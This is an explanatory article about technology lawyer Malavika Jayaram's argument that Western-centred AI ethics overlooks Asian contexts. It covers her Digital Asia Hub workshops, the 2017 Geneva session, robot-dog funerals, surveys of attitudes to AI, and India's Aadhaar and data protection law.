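# Malavika Jayaram on Asian and non-Western perspectives in AI ethics and governance

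## Who is Malavika Jayaram, and where has she made this case?

Malavika Jayaram is a technology lawyer and the executive director of Digital Asia Hub, a non-profit research centre in Hong Kong that studies the internet and society in Asia. She argues that people discuss the ethics of artificial intelligence with American and European stories, laws and problems in mind, and that these fit much of Asia badly, so the resulting rules will miss many of the harms and uses that matter most there. She wants people from Asia and the rest of the majority world (a name for Asia, Africa and Latin America that stresses their large population) to help write the rules.

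Jayaram made most of this case between 2014 and 2019, in talks and at events that she often organised herself. The fullest record is a captioned transcript of a session in Geneva in December 2017.

### From technology law to Digital Asia Hub

Jayaram studied at the National Law School of India and earned a master's degree in law from Northwestern University in Chicago. In 1997 she taught India's first course on information technology and law. She spent eight years in London, at the law firm Allen & Overy and as technology counsel at Citigroup, and was also a partner in the Indian firm Jayaram & Jayaram, according to Digital Asia Hub's announcement of her appointment.

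Jayaram's activism on biometrics, data privacy and inequality in India and the majority world led her out of legal practice, according to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's centre for research on the internet and society. She was particularly concerned with biometrics, the use of fingerprints and other bodily measurements to identify people. In 2009 she became a fellow of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, and helped start its privacy programme. India was then beginning to build Aadhaar, a national identity system that links a number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans.

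She then spent three years as a fellow at Berkman Klein. In May 2014 she gave a talk there called "Does Size Matter? A Tale of Performing Welfare, Producing Bodies and Faking Identity". According to the announcement, the talk would offer a view "somewhat different from the traditional western focus of privacy". So before she turned to AI, she already had the outline of her later argument, that a debate's Western default hides things and people elsewhere should get to say what those things are.

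Digital Asia Hub's *Executive Director* (2015), dated 12 October 2015, announces Jayaram's appointment as the hub's first head. Berkman Klein had incubated the hub with academic, business and civil society partners, and Urs Gasser, who then ran Berkman Klein, chaired the hub's board. The hub is a platform for non-Western perspectives, though it began as a Harvard spin-off. In a 2017 proposal, Jayaram described herself as based in Hong Kong, of Indian ethnicity and a British citizen.

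### The frameworks of 2016 and 2017

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles, such as fairness or transparency, meant to guide how people build and use AI. Most are voluntary, but they can still matter a good deal because companies cite them and lawmakers who need a starting vocabulary tend to borrow one that already exists.

AI ethics principles were still very new when Jayaram began her work on AI. The most ambitious example was "Ethically Aligned Design", from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York. The IEEE released a first draft for public discussion in December 2016 and a second a year later. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California. Large American technology companies had already founded the Partnership on AI,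 which had its own short list of commitments and soon admitted non-profits. Google did not publish its own AI principles until June 2018.

Jayaram's complaint was about who took part in the conversation, and in what language. Asia did take some part, and she praised Japan, which had drafted a detailed policy framework for AI research and development and taken it to an international forum before settling a national policy. She has also sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative behind the engineers' document, according to *Malavika Jayaram*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. She appears to have had the document translated into Korean and Japanese because, in roughly her words, without a translation people "are not actually even talking about the same things".

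### Three workshops

Between November 2016 and March 2017 Digital Asia Hub held three meetings under the title "AI in Asia".

The first took place at the University of Hong Kong on 21 November 2016. Digital Asia Hub designed it as a framing event for scholars, policymakers, investors, technologists and artists, and Jayaram later said that participants found they did not even share a vocabulary. Sara M. Watson, a technology critic who was the Hub's writer-in-residence, describes the day in *Encounters with Other Intelligences* (Watson, 2016), including an ice-breaker she ran with a colleague, Tim Maly. Some groups wrote the names of smart objects they had recently encountered on cards, and others wrote down characters from childhood, myth or folklore. Everyone then shuffled the objects and characters together and imagined the object with the character's personality. One participant drew facial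 recognition and the spirit of Burning Man, the desert festival where people go to be whoever they like.

The exercise made participants start from their own stories about minds that are not human. Rahul Batra also spoke about machine learning for Burmese, the language of Myanmar, where hate speech on Facebook was feeding violence against Rohingya Muslims. Watson concluded that differences of culture and language limit how far ethics and values generalise, a view Jayaram plainly shares.

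The next event was in Seoul on 16 December 2016, with the theme "Ethics, Safety and Societal Impact". Its five panels covered ethics, law, safety, societal impact and transparency. Digital Asia Hub lists lawyers, data scientists, ethicists, engineers, social scientists and entrepreneurs from Asia, Europe and the United States among the guests. The partners included a research institute of South Korea's Supreme Court and Open Net Korea, a digital rights group. Jin-Hyung Kim, of South Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Gasser gave the two keynotes.

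The last and largest meeting, on "AI for Social Good", was at Waseda University in Tokyo on 6 and 7 March 2017. Jayaram thought Japan a natural place for that theme because people there had adopted the technology so readily, but she disliked the related phrase "beneficial AI". She said it implies a great mass of evil AI on the other side, and that nobody feels the need to talk that way about other technologies. Sessions covered government, health, labour and creativity. The speakers included the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, an official from the research institute of Japan's communications ministry, and two members of Google's machine learning team. On the second morning, the academics did an exercise on what they should do next, using "Ethically Aligned Design" to prompt discussion.

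Digital Asia Hub's published agenda for the Tokyo meeting shows roughly whose perspectives these were. Of the seventeen panellists in the first day's four sessions, nine worked for institutions in Europe or the United States and seven for institutions in Japan. Only one, Danit Gal of Tencent and Peking University, worked elsewhere in Asia. Where people work is a poor guide to where they come from or what they think, and the Hong Kong and Seoul meetings may have had a different balance. Still, that day's findings about "Asia" are largely about Japan, as discussed with Western academics.

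### Money, and why there was an art show

The Hub thanks many supporters of the series but doesn't say which gave money and which provided venues. Google's Asia-Pacific arm is on the list for Hong Kong, and the Tokyo agenda credits it with supporting the whole series. A later overview by Digital Asia Hub adds DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Universities, a museum, start-ups and Korean public bodies make up much of the rest.

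Google therefore helped pay for, or at least host, a debate about the dominance of companies like Google, and it also provided speakers. There is no evidence in the record that it set the agenda. In Geneva, with Google's regional policy head on the panel, Jayaram raised the fear that only the really big companies have enough data to compete, though she also credited Google with making its machine learning tools free to use. Readers who find the events gentle on large American firms can reasonably take the funding into account.

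She invited artists and humanities scholars because, she said, technologists have a "strangle hold" on discussion of the subject in Asia. In her view, policymakers come second, whether or not they understand the technology, and everyone else is far behind. She also thinks artists and writers notice what is new well before law and policy catch up.

So Jayaram organised a pop-up art show at the Hong Kong Maritime Museum on the evening of the first workshop, with works made with AI and works critical of it. Some played with the trolley problem, a puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Another example concerned the Face of Litter, a Hong Kong campaign that took DNA from discarded cups and other rubbish and reconstructed the faces of the people who had dropped them, to shame them. Jayaram says a computer science professor kept looking at the agenda and asking why there was an art show.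 After a couple of glasses of wine, the professor told her that everything else that day had been familiar, but the art "totally blew my mind". This is one anecdote from the organiser, but it shows that she hoped the art would reach the engineers.

### The Geneva session

Jayaram presented the results at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. The session was titled "Artificial Intelligence in Asia: What's Similar, What's Different? Findings from our AI Workshops".

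In their written proposal, Jayaram and her Hub colleague Julianne Chan (2017) asked whether the attention to health, ageing and the augmentation of human abilities was peculiar to Asia, whether machine intelligence seemed less creepy in cultures used to legendary spirits, and whether the lack of legal safeguards was an advantage that spurred innovation or a gap to close. They wanted a conversation about ethics before governments wrote policies that took the business case for AI as given. They also hoped AI would not repeat a familiar pattern, in which Silicon Valley develops a technology and exports it "fully-formed", leaving everyone else little to do except adopt it.

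Besides Jayaram, the panel consisted of:

- Vidushi Marda, a lawyer at Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression
- Kyung Sin Park, a law professor at Korea University and co-founder of Open Net Korea
- Elonnai Hickok of CIS, with new research on AI in Indian healthcare
- Jac sm Kee of the Association for Progressive Communications, where she led the women's rights programme
- Danit Gal, by then the outreach chair of the IEEE's AI ethics initiative
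- Jake Lucchi, who worked on AI policy for Google in Hong Kong

Two of the guests had ties to the frameworks under discussion. Marda's organisation, for example, belonged to both the IEEE initiative and the Partnership on AI.

Jayaram spoke first and longest, with slides. She chose a picture of a Japanese priest conducting a funeral for robot dogs to sum up the series. She then asked each panellist for a utopia, a dystopia or a favourite story. Marda wished it were fashionable to be slow and deliberate about AI instead of racing. Park wanted "data socialism", by which he meant roughly equal access to the data AI systems learn from.

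The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (2017), comes from live captioning, and its preface says it "should not be treated as an authoritative record". The captions give Sony's robot dog Aibo as "eye bowl" and Berkman as "Brookman". "The Tripoli document" is almost certainly the IEEE's, since engineers pronounce the name "I triple E". Question marks in brackets show where the captioner missed a word. The general argument is still clear, but the exact wording may often be wrong.

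Jayaram's remarks need careful attribution because she moves quickly between her own opinions, comments she heard at the workshops (usually from speakers she does not name) and general impressions of what "came up". It is also easy to credit her with points made by the other panellists. The remarks about Aadhaar, for example, are Marda's. Her general impressions are not based on a survey or count. They come from people who accepted an invitation to a workshop on AI, many of whom built the technology for a living. Jayaram says of the cheerful examples they offered that "we almost had to remind them to be worried", but this may reflect who attended the workshops rather than attitudes across Asia.

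### Where the record ends

The Hub had promised a white paper after the workshops, and nine months after Tokyo, Jayaram told the Geneva audience that a report was still on its way. She also announced case studies, a volume of essays on non-Western AI futures, and a "cookbook" of recipes for good AI policy. The Hub's overview of its AI work from 2016 to 2019 mentions no white paper. It lists the workshops, a roundtable with Latin American experts, a 2019 conference on fairness and accountability, and *Drones and Dreams*, a collection of science fiction stories that grew out of a two-day writing workshop in December 2018. In a short video from January 2017, Jayaram discusses the language people use for AI and its effects in different Asian countries, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary. A story collection suits her interest in whose stories get told, but nobody can check her findings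 against a dataset or a fully developed written argument.

There is less evidence of her views after 2019. From 2020 to 2023 she convened Platform Futures, a programme of comparative research on data and online platforms in the Asia-Pacific region, which touches on AI but is not about it. In July 2023 she gave a keynote at the IAPP Asia Privacy Forum in Singapore, according to Digital Asia Hub's newsletter (2023), which does not describe what she argued. Her seats on the programming committee of a Brussels privacy conference and the advisory board of an Australian research centre show that she stayed in the field, but not what she argued. Searches for a statement by her on AI from 2024, 2025 or 2026 found none, which is weak evidence that she made none. Her known views therefore predate ChatGPT, and we cannot tell from the views she held in 2017 what she thinks of today's systems.

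It is hard to tell whether the Hub is still active, but most likely it still exists and has gone quiet. Digital Asia Hub's *A Year in Review* (2022) names nine people who joined its projects and core team that year. In July 2023 the Hub brought more than 70 scholars to Chiang Mai in Thailand for a conference on the Chinese internet in the Global South. Digital Asia Hub's *CIRC 2023* (2023), the post about that conference, went up on 14 August 2023 and was still the newest item on the Hub's news page in August 2026. Jayaram's Berkman Klein profile still describes her as the Hub's executive director. The profile mentions the 2025 closure of CIS, her old base in India, so someone has updated it since then.

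## What does she say Western ideas about AI miss in Asian cultures?

Jayaram told the Geneva audience that she started the workshops partly out of boredom. She kept hearing "really old science fiction dystopias" in discussions of AI, including in places where they made little sense. She never set her argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The stories people know about AI shape which risks they notice and which uses seem normal to them.
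2. The stories in most debates about AI are Western science-fiction dystopias.
3. These fit much of Asia poorly, because people there grew up with different stories about minds that are not human.
4. So anyone who lists the ethical problems of AI with those dystopias in mind will leave things out.

Kanta Dihal, a researcher in Britain who studies stories about AI, agrees with much of this. In Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, she says that stories influence how people deploy AI more than they influence most sciences, because AI has a long history in fiction. She also found that British and American media draw on very few stories, mostly the Terminator films and Isaac Asimov's work. Her claim about influence is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a film changes a policy.

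The second step is probably too strong. Dystopias dominate films and headlines, but specialists were already discussing more ordinary topics in 2016. The programme of Jayaram's Seoul workshop, Open Net Korea's *AI in Asia* (2016), includes talks on open data, abuse in online game chats and the law of self-driving cars. If the specialists' list was incomplete, Terminator-style dystopias were only part of the reason.

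### Funerals for robot dogs

Her main example is a picture of a priest conducting a funeral for Aibos, the dog-shaped robots that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006. She says Sony stopped supporting the robots in 2014, and owners were so distraught that they went to therapy and held funerals in "very serious temples". She thinks people usually imagine AI as something external and without a body, or as a slave that lifts heavy things, but the Aibo owners wanted company. She groups the Aibos with earlier and later digital companions, from Tamagotchi, the pocket digital pets of the 1990s, to virtual girlfriends and online avatars.

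The Aibo funerals are real, but she simplifies them. According to Satō's *Remembering AIBO* (2016), Sony sold about 150,000 of the robots and stopped repairing them when it ran out of spare parts. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, took over the repairs with his company, A-Fun, which could get parts only by dismantling other Aibos. The staff called these robots donors and felt uneasy about cutting up something an owner had treasured, so they asked Bungen Ōi, the head priest of a temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, to hold a service beforehand. The first service, in January 2015, was for 17 robots. According to National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, the total had reached about 800 by April 2018. That is about half a percent of all the Aibos sold.

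A repair company therefore organised the funerals, at one temple, out of respect before taking the robots apart. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the April 2018 service, where about fifty people watched Ōi chant for 109 robots. A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners, and afterwards the employees boxed up the robots and sent them off for parts. Neither Satō nor National Geographic mentions any counselling.

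Japanese temples have long held services for worn-out sewing needles and dolls, so a service for a robot doesn't show that the mourners simply believe it has a soul. Ōi often jokes in his approach to the robots, and he told Satō that an Aibo has no feelings but "acts as a mirror for human emotions". The anthropologists White and Katsuno tried for months to establish what he and other priests believed. They concluded that people enjoyed leaving the question open, and that amusement was a large part of the attachment.

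Sony worked hard to produce this attachment. White and Katsuno explain that its engineers wanted the robot to have a "sense of life", which required surprise and charm as well as realistic movement. They took Asimov's three laws of robotics, kept the rule against harming humans and rewrote the other two. Under the new laws, the robot had to love its owner and put up with the owner's sloppy talk, but sometimes say something nasty back. The engineers based its emotions on a theory of universal facial expressions by Paul Ekman, an American psychologist. Masahiro Fujita, the project's leading AI expert, had called for a whole industry of robot entertainment in 1998, and he spoke at Jayaram's Tokyo meeting, according to the agenda in Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia* (2017). So the example she chose to sum up Asia's difference drew a good deal on Western fiction and psychology, and was also part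 of a company's plan to sell robots.

The case still supports her conclusion. The owners suffered because a manufacturer ran out of parts, and films about killer machines don't prepare anyone for that. Her example also raises the questions of how long a company should support a product that its customers treat as family, and whether it is acceptable to design a product so that people will love it. Jayaram didn't ask these questions in Geneva, but they have become more pressing since Sony brought the robot back in 2018. One of Sony's managers has said that the new dog's "essence" lives on the company's servers, so owners may depend on Sony even more than before.

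Jayaram saw early that companionship mattered, but it is no longer a good example of something peculiar to Asia, if it ever was. One of the Geneva panellists brought up Replika, a companion chatbot from San Francisco whose users describe talking to it as the least judgemental conversation they have had. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI experts forecast that 10% of American adults will use an AI companion every day by 2027, and 30% by 2040.

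### Spirits, confidants and carers

Jayaram says a keynote speaker in Seoul talked about "living with other intelligences". By this account, people in the region have always lived with spirits, spirit animals and gods who have personalities, so a phone assistant with a personality doesn't seem alien to them. This is her best evidence for the third step, but it is hard to trace. The Seoul programme lists no keynote on this theme, either by the two opening speakers or by Jayaram, who closed the day. The phrase "other intelligences" also appears in the title of Watson's essay about the Hong Kong workshop, so Jayaram may have conflated the two events.

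Other speakers in Seoul saw robots less as companions. Open Net Korea's *No Worries About AI Robots, for Now* (2016), the text of a talk from the workshop, describes today's robots as things that people will own and control "as slaves". Jayaram thought people in Asia had moved beyond this view.

She had firmer examples of people confiding in machines. At one workshop, someone demonstrated AI therapists made in Japan. People had expected to feel strange telling their secrets to something that wasn't real, but they felt freer because nothing was judging them. Jayaram found this paradoxical because a human listener forgets, while the machine stores "every single horrible thing you told it". Indian health start-ups had told Elonnai Hickok that users found a mental health chatbot empathetic and preferred it to talking to their families. The start-ups were reporting on their own product, so this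 is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

Danit Gal described Chinese toys that look like anime characters, talk to lonely children and teach them English while their parents are at work. Stories of abuse by carers and kindergartens had made parents afraid to leave their children with strangers. Gal thought the toys looked "very utopian" to local people and completely dystopian to Westerners. If she was right, a Western ethicist who saw only the surveillance would overlook the parents' fear of strangers, and the parents might not notice the surveillance.

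People in Japan and Hong Kong are living longer and having fewer children, and workshop participants repeatedly described AI as a solution to "missing workforces". Jayaram said that people were not having children "largely because of companion robots removing the need to have sex". This is implausible, because Japan's birth rate fell below replacement level in the 1970s, decades before the robot dog Aibo went on sale. She also mentioned all-consuming work and complicated relationships, which are much more likely causes. By contrast, the robot makers whom White and Katsuno studied thought robots could help with a lack of intimacy, which they blamed on a stagnant economy and weaker family ties.

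### Machines instead of immigrants

Jayaram described a Japanese participant at the Tokyo meeting who said people there were comfortable with robots at home because "we really don't want immigrants". He said they would rather trust a machine that spoke Japanese and embodied their culture than let foreigners fill jobs that had no one left to do them. People said they couldn't believe he had said it out loud. Jayaram called the remark "deeply politically incorrect" and a "real Eureka moment".

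One man's remark is weak evidence about Japan, and the reaction shows that others there either disagreed or thought it should not be said. But it is a very good ethical example. AI ethics frameworks mostly cover how a system treats its users and the people it evaluates. A care robot could be safe, private and perfectly fair to its elderly owner, and pass every check. The exclusion lies in the reason for buying the robot, which would not appear in its technical record. The person excluded is a foreign care worker who will never encounter the robot.

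But the local value is the problem here. If Jayaram is arguing that AI ethics should follow local values, she has to accept this one, which she clearly doesn't want to do. A more modest version of her argument is that people who write rules need to know local values to understand what the technology is for. The Tokyo remark supports this version without requiring anyone to approve of the local value.

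The modest version fits how she tells the story, but people can know that a value exists without knowing whether to respect it, and in Geneva she offered no test for deciding. Any test that protected the foreign care worker would have to rest on something beyond the preferences of the people in that room, most likely human rights. That matters all the more because governments can also use culture as an excuse for weak rights.

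### "Beneficial AI" and "robot armies"

Jayaram dislikes the phrase "beneficial AI" for the same reason. People who use it are still responding to dystopian ideas about AI, because they are reassuring listeners who may not have been afraid.

She is only partly right that people single AI out in this way, since supporters of nuclear power promoted "Atoms for Peace" in the 1950s. Some people who use the phrase also mean something more precise. The first Asilomar principle contrasts beneficial intelligence with "undirected" intelligence, meaning capable systems that nobody has aimed at a good purpose. Her complaint could equally be made about the name of her own Tokyo meeting, "AI for Social Good".

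In her 2017 video *The Geographic Opportunities and Challenges of AI*, Jayaram objects to the extreme claims that AI will solve every problem or that "robot armies are going to kill everyone". She also says many people treat "big data", "analytics" and "artificial intelligence" as synonyms, although a system can automate a task without any AI. The distinction matters because a rule written for learning systems may be useless for a simple automated one. But she says people make the same mistake outside Asia, so her criticism applies to public debate everywhere.

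### Writing other stories

In her introduction to Digital Asia Hub's *Drones and Dreams*, Amy Johnson complains that utopias, dystopias and moral panics, particularly Western ones, dominate conversations about AI. The book was an attempt to provide some alternatives. Jayaram invited Johnson, who studied science and technology at MIT, to design the Singapore writing workshop that produced it and to edit the results. The workshop was open to anyone who wanted to speculate, including people who were neither writers nor technologists. The Hub wanted the book ready for its January 2019 conference on fairness, so that researchers from elsewhere would read it.

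The stories feature would-be citizens stuck in limbo, software that doctors prescribe for grief, cars that run on Vedic principles and cryptocurrency for the dead. One sketch, reprinted in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Drones & Dreams* (2019), follows Bennie, who catches stray nanobots for a living. Bennie's team gets about 500 calls a day and can't find enough staff, and typhoon season makes everything worse. In this future, tired, overstretched people deal with a maintenance problem rather than a threat to humanity's survival.

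That adds to the usual stock of stories, though the book also has rogue drones, and Big Sky Library's *Drones & Dreams* lists a piece called "A Eulogy for a Species". The collection is in English, and most of it came out of one weekend in Singapore. It shows that people with ties to Asia can imagine AI differently when asked, but it doesn't show how most people in Asia already imagine it.

### Do people in Asia find AI less alien?

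Surveys can test part of this. Ipsos, a polling company, asks people every year whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and separately whether these make them nervous. The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI. Ipsos (2026) gives newer figures for Asia and the Pacific:

| Country | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% |
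| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% |

Excitement was also high in China (83%), Indonesia (76%) and South Korea (74%). So people in much of Asia are more excited about AI than Australians and New Zealanders are, as one would expect from Jayaram's account.

Japan doesn't fit, because people there reported less excitement as well as less nervousness. The low nervousness is what you would expect if AI seemed familiar, but the low excitement is hard to reconcile with her argument, since the robot funerals, the AI therapists and the remark about immigrants all come from Japan. Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2017), a memo on a separate Seoul workshop in June 2017, records participants saying that people in countries like Japan discourage discussion of AI in some sectors or treat it as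 taboo.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Latin America, like people in Asia, are more likely than average to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks. *'Fear is a privilege'* (Abdelsattar, 2025) reports that Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist, contrasts optimism across the Global South with Western pessimism. Hope of economic gain seems a simpler explanation for this enthusiasm than belief in spirits. Kyung Sin Park made a similar point in Geneva, worrying that Asian countries valued AI for its economic potential and neglected its social potential.

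People can be excited about AI and still be uneasy about it. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. In China, 79% of people told Ipsos that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

Jayaram's impression that people in Asia had "less fear about displacement" looks doubtful too. The June 2017 memo lists job losses among the most frequently discussed topics. In 2026, only 14% of South Koreans expected AI to improve the job market, while 55% expected it to worsen it. People in China, India and Thailand were more hopeful about their own work than about the job market.

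Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew Research Center asked people whether they were mainly excited about AI, mainly concerned or equally both, no more than three in ten were mainly excited in any country. South Korea still stood out, with only 16% mainly concerned. Pew also found that just 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan and the United States. Stanford HAI warns that one online survey over-represents young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Ipsos also surveys people mostly online, so its figures for India probably describe people who already know something about AI.

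### Is there an Asian perspective at all?

Japan's odd position suggests a broader objection, that "Asia" is too varied to have a single perspective. Two of Jayaram's panellists came close to saying this. Gal warned against reducing AI to a race between China and the United States, because people in each country use the same code for different purposes and have different ideas about data. Jac sm Kee, who works in Malaysia, joked that China was "white Asia" and very different from the rest of the region.

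Kee had also come straight from a session on getting cheap internet access to the half of the world still offline, and said that hearing about funerals for robot dogs ten minutes later was like living in "parallel universes". This is a serious criticism of Jayaram's choice of example, because an expensive Japanese toy is an odd way to represent a region where many people could not yet get online.

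Describing Asians as at home with robots also risks stereotyping them. Japanese roboticists often say that their country's interest in robots comes from an ancient belief that objects have spirits, and Ōi credits a sensibility "particular to Japanese" in a prayer for the Aibos. White and Katsuno side with scholars who criticise the idea of a uniform Japanese animism. American science fiction has long used East Asian imagery to signal a future in which people and machines are hard to tell apart. Chartable's *Fighting Fears and Fantasies of East Asia (and AI)*, a podcast episode summary, connects this habit, called techno-Orientalism, with old slurs about East Asians as mechanical people, which describing Asians as at home with robots can repeat even when meant as praise.

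Jayaram sometimes generalises in this way herself. She listed among the workshops' lessons the view that imagination and storytelling are "not as strong" in many Asian countries that rely on rote learning. This is hard to reconcile with her hope that Asian storytelling will correct Western storytelling.

Her main claim doesn't depend on a shared Asian outlook. To show that the usual list of problems is incomplete, she only needs cases that it leaves out, and a temple in Chiba can provide one. She would need a shared outlook only if she claimed to know what Asians think, and in the 2017 video she says that Asia is "not a monolithic thing". In the same video, she expects Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore to cope better with AI than poorer countries, which she says "don't quite understand what's going to hit them".

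Her events mostly followed this approach. She asked each Geneva panellist to answer from their own context, and the session's title referred to similarities as well as differences. She also announced further meetings in India and Indonesia, two very large countries where none of the first three workshops had been held. Those meetings would have tested her impressions, but Digital Asia Hub's overview of the series doesn't list a meeting in either country.

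## How do law, data and development change the risks of AI in Asia?

Much of what Jayaram later said about AI and the law began with her criticism of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Supporters hoped it would cut fraud and help people without identity documents open bank accounts.

Jayaram (2013), in *India's Identity Crisis*, accepted that many Indians lacked identity documents and that this needed fixing. But nobody had ever tried biometrics on so many people. Almost 530 million had enrolled in the biometric identity scheme, and Parliament had still passed no law to govern it. Manual labour wears away fingerprints, and malnutrition and cataracts can affect the iris, so the scanners were most likely to fail to read the poor people who most needed the benefits.

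By her Berkman talk in May 2014, the number was close to 600 million. According to the talk's abstract, *Does Size Matter?* (Berkman Center, 2014), she planned to describe a "welfare industrial complex" that treats the poor as the next emerging market. She also feared that technologies of control would spread abroad after India had tested them on a huge population with little power to refuse. Harvard's student newspaper, the *Crimson*, reported that she showed advertisements urging people to enrol and "feel proud to be Indian". She called this "a very seductive vision of inclusion and belonging".

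Western debates about privacy often assume a person who wants the state to leave them alone. A labourer who depends on subsidised food needs the state to notice her, and she can't keep her fingerprints private if she has to scan them to get that food. Jayaram wanted to discuss what autonomy means for people in that position.

In *Aadhaar debate*, an essay for the Indian news site Scroll.in, Jayaram (2015) attacked the claim that privacy has no place in Indian culture. She wanted to keep the right to privacy rather than dismiss it as a Western idea, but she thought the usual account of it was too narrow because it treated privacy as an individual, even selfish, interest. Privacy also protects equality, because examiners who can't see a name can't mark a paper down for it, and marginalised people can speak more freely when they are anonymous.

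### The data paradox

In Geneva, Jayaram made a similar argument about training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. It takes up only a few sentences of the Internet Governance Forum transcript, and filled out a little it goes like this:

1. A system works best for people like those in its training data.
2. Many people in Asia produce little data, so they are missing from it and miss out on the benefits.
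3. If they do take part, the data also records how society already treats them.
4. A system that learns from this data will repeat that treatment, and may amplify it.

Her summary was "damned if you do, damned if you don't".

Her 2013 essay contains a good example, though she didn't make the connection herself. Aadhaar let people register as transgender, and some LGBT Indians asked whether this was real inclusion or a new way to list and target them. Aadhaar only checks who someone is, but suppose a state government trains software on past food subsidy claims to flag fraud. Transgender women who stay off the register get no subsidy, so their claims are missing from the training data. If one of them applies later with papers that don't match her appearance, the software may flag her because it was trained on very few genuine claims like hers.

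If she and thousands of others had registered from the start, the software would have plenty of examples, but officials who distrusted transgender people would have decided many of the claims. The software would therefore learn to associate such claims with fraud, and the new category would make them easy to pick out.

More data would help in the first situation but not in the second, where the software treats the officials' prejudice as the right answer. There, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of the old claims and correct the record. This is slow and expensive but possible, so the state can count people without trusting every old decision about them, and the paradox is easier to resolve than Jayaram's phrase suggests.

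Jac sm Kee, who works with women and queer people, told the same panel that data can also misrepresent people, and that it can greatly overrepresent people society sees as deviant.

### Wanting to be counted

Vidushi Marda thought that Western worries about data protection misread India. She said people there were asking the government to add them to its dataset because being a data subject is "a sign of power" and a way to show the state that they exist and deserve help.

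But in her 2015 essay Jayaram argued that signing up out of fear of exclusion "is hardly voluntary", and a long queue at an enrolment centre fits her account as well as Marda's. Singh (2019), in *Aadhaar and data privacy*, examined statements from people who had lost welfare benefits because of Aadhaar and found some support for both accounts. These people badly wanted the state to recognise them, but the burden of proving who they were fell heavily on them. Singh treats this as an injury to their dignity, and therefore as a privacy problem. Marda's point explains why poor people may want to be in the database, but it doesn't show that they accept everything the state does with it. Marda also warned that the promise of efficiency for 1.3 billion people distracts from slower harms to privacy and free expression.

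Elonnai Hickok gave the panel's clearest example of missing data, from a round table her organisation, CIS, had held with health start-ups in Bangalore. The start-ups said that India had little open medical data, so they built prototypes on American or British data. They showed the prototypes to hospitals, which then became more willing to share patient records. The start-ups had to retrain their systems for Indian patients, using records that were sometimes just photographs of doctors' notes.

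Hospitals and doctors often asked the start-ups for proof of a clinical trial. The start-ups thought this was a standard for drugs and didn't suit their products. That view serves the companies' interests, and a hospital has good reason to want a trial of a tool first trained on data from American patients. Hickok gave no figures for how much worse the prototypes did in India, so her example shows how the mismatch arises but not how much harm it does.

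### Trials where the law is weak

A participant from Pakistan suggested that developing countries could host pilot projects for the leading AI economies. Jayaram said she was "all for pilots", and that biometric schemes would have been much better if someone had first tested their side effects. But she said companies and governments often run pilots in what she thinks of as "low rights" countries, as "a sort of arbitrage". A company can exploit the difference in laws by testing a system where there is no data protection, avoiding the cost of complying with stricter rules, and selling the finished product elsewhere. She wanted pilots to be accompanied by laws, and to trigger reform where the law was missing.

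The incentive is plausible, but Jayaram named no company or trial, so her claim that this happens "often" is an impression. Aadhaar supports only part of her argument. India tested an enormous system on its own citizens in a legal vacuum, but this was a government project, not a case of a foreign company choosing India because of the vacuum.

Aadhaar shows why the timing of reform matters. In 2015 Jayaram warned that if enrolment continued, the government could argue that the scheme was too big to fail and that it was too late to turn back. Three years later, according to Singh, the Supreme Court ruled that the government was justified in restricting individual privacy to deliver welfare openly and without corruption. The court might have ruled the same way on a small pilot, but lawmakers find it much harder to reject a system that hundreds of millions of people already use. "Hand in hand"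 may therefore be too weak a demand, and the basic protections should come before the trial grows.

### Consent and India's new law

Jayaram told the Geneva audience that consent doesn't work, especially when devices gather data from people's surroundings. Someone who walks past a camera or talks near a microphone has no chance to refuse.

Jayaram's objections to consent under Aadhaar were different, and a better consent form would do little to address them. People were asked for consent, but they couldn't realistically refuse once the government had tied the number to services they needed. She added that nobody can give informed consent to future uses they don't know about, and that no authority could police every contractor holding the data.

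When the panel met, India had no data protection law. Parliament passed one in August 2023, and the government issued detailed rules in November 2025, but most of the law is not yet in force. The sections that create a Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025, according to the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). The main rights and duties, along with the penalties, start eighteen months later, in May 2027. Fines for failing to keep data secure can reach 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

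Another part of India's data protection law took effect on 13 November 2026. Companies can now apply to become consent managers, which will let people give and withdraw permission for many services in one place, according to Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026). The Data Protection Board is supposed to handle these applications, but it has no members yet. An official said that the government had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*). Nine years after Geneva, Indians have a data protection law but can't yet use most of it.

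Even when fully in force, the Act will address only some of Jayaram's objections. Consent will have to be free, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. A private company that records identifiable people will need their consent unless a listed exception applies. As written, this rule covers much of the data that devices collect from people's surroundings.

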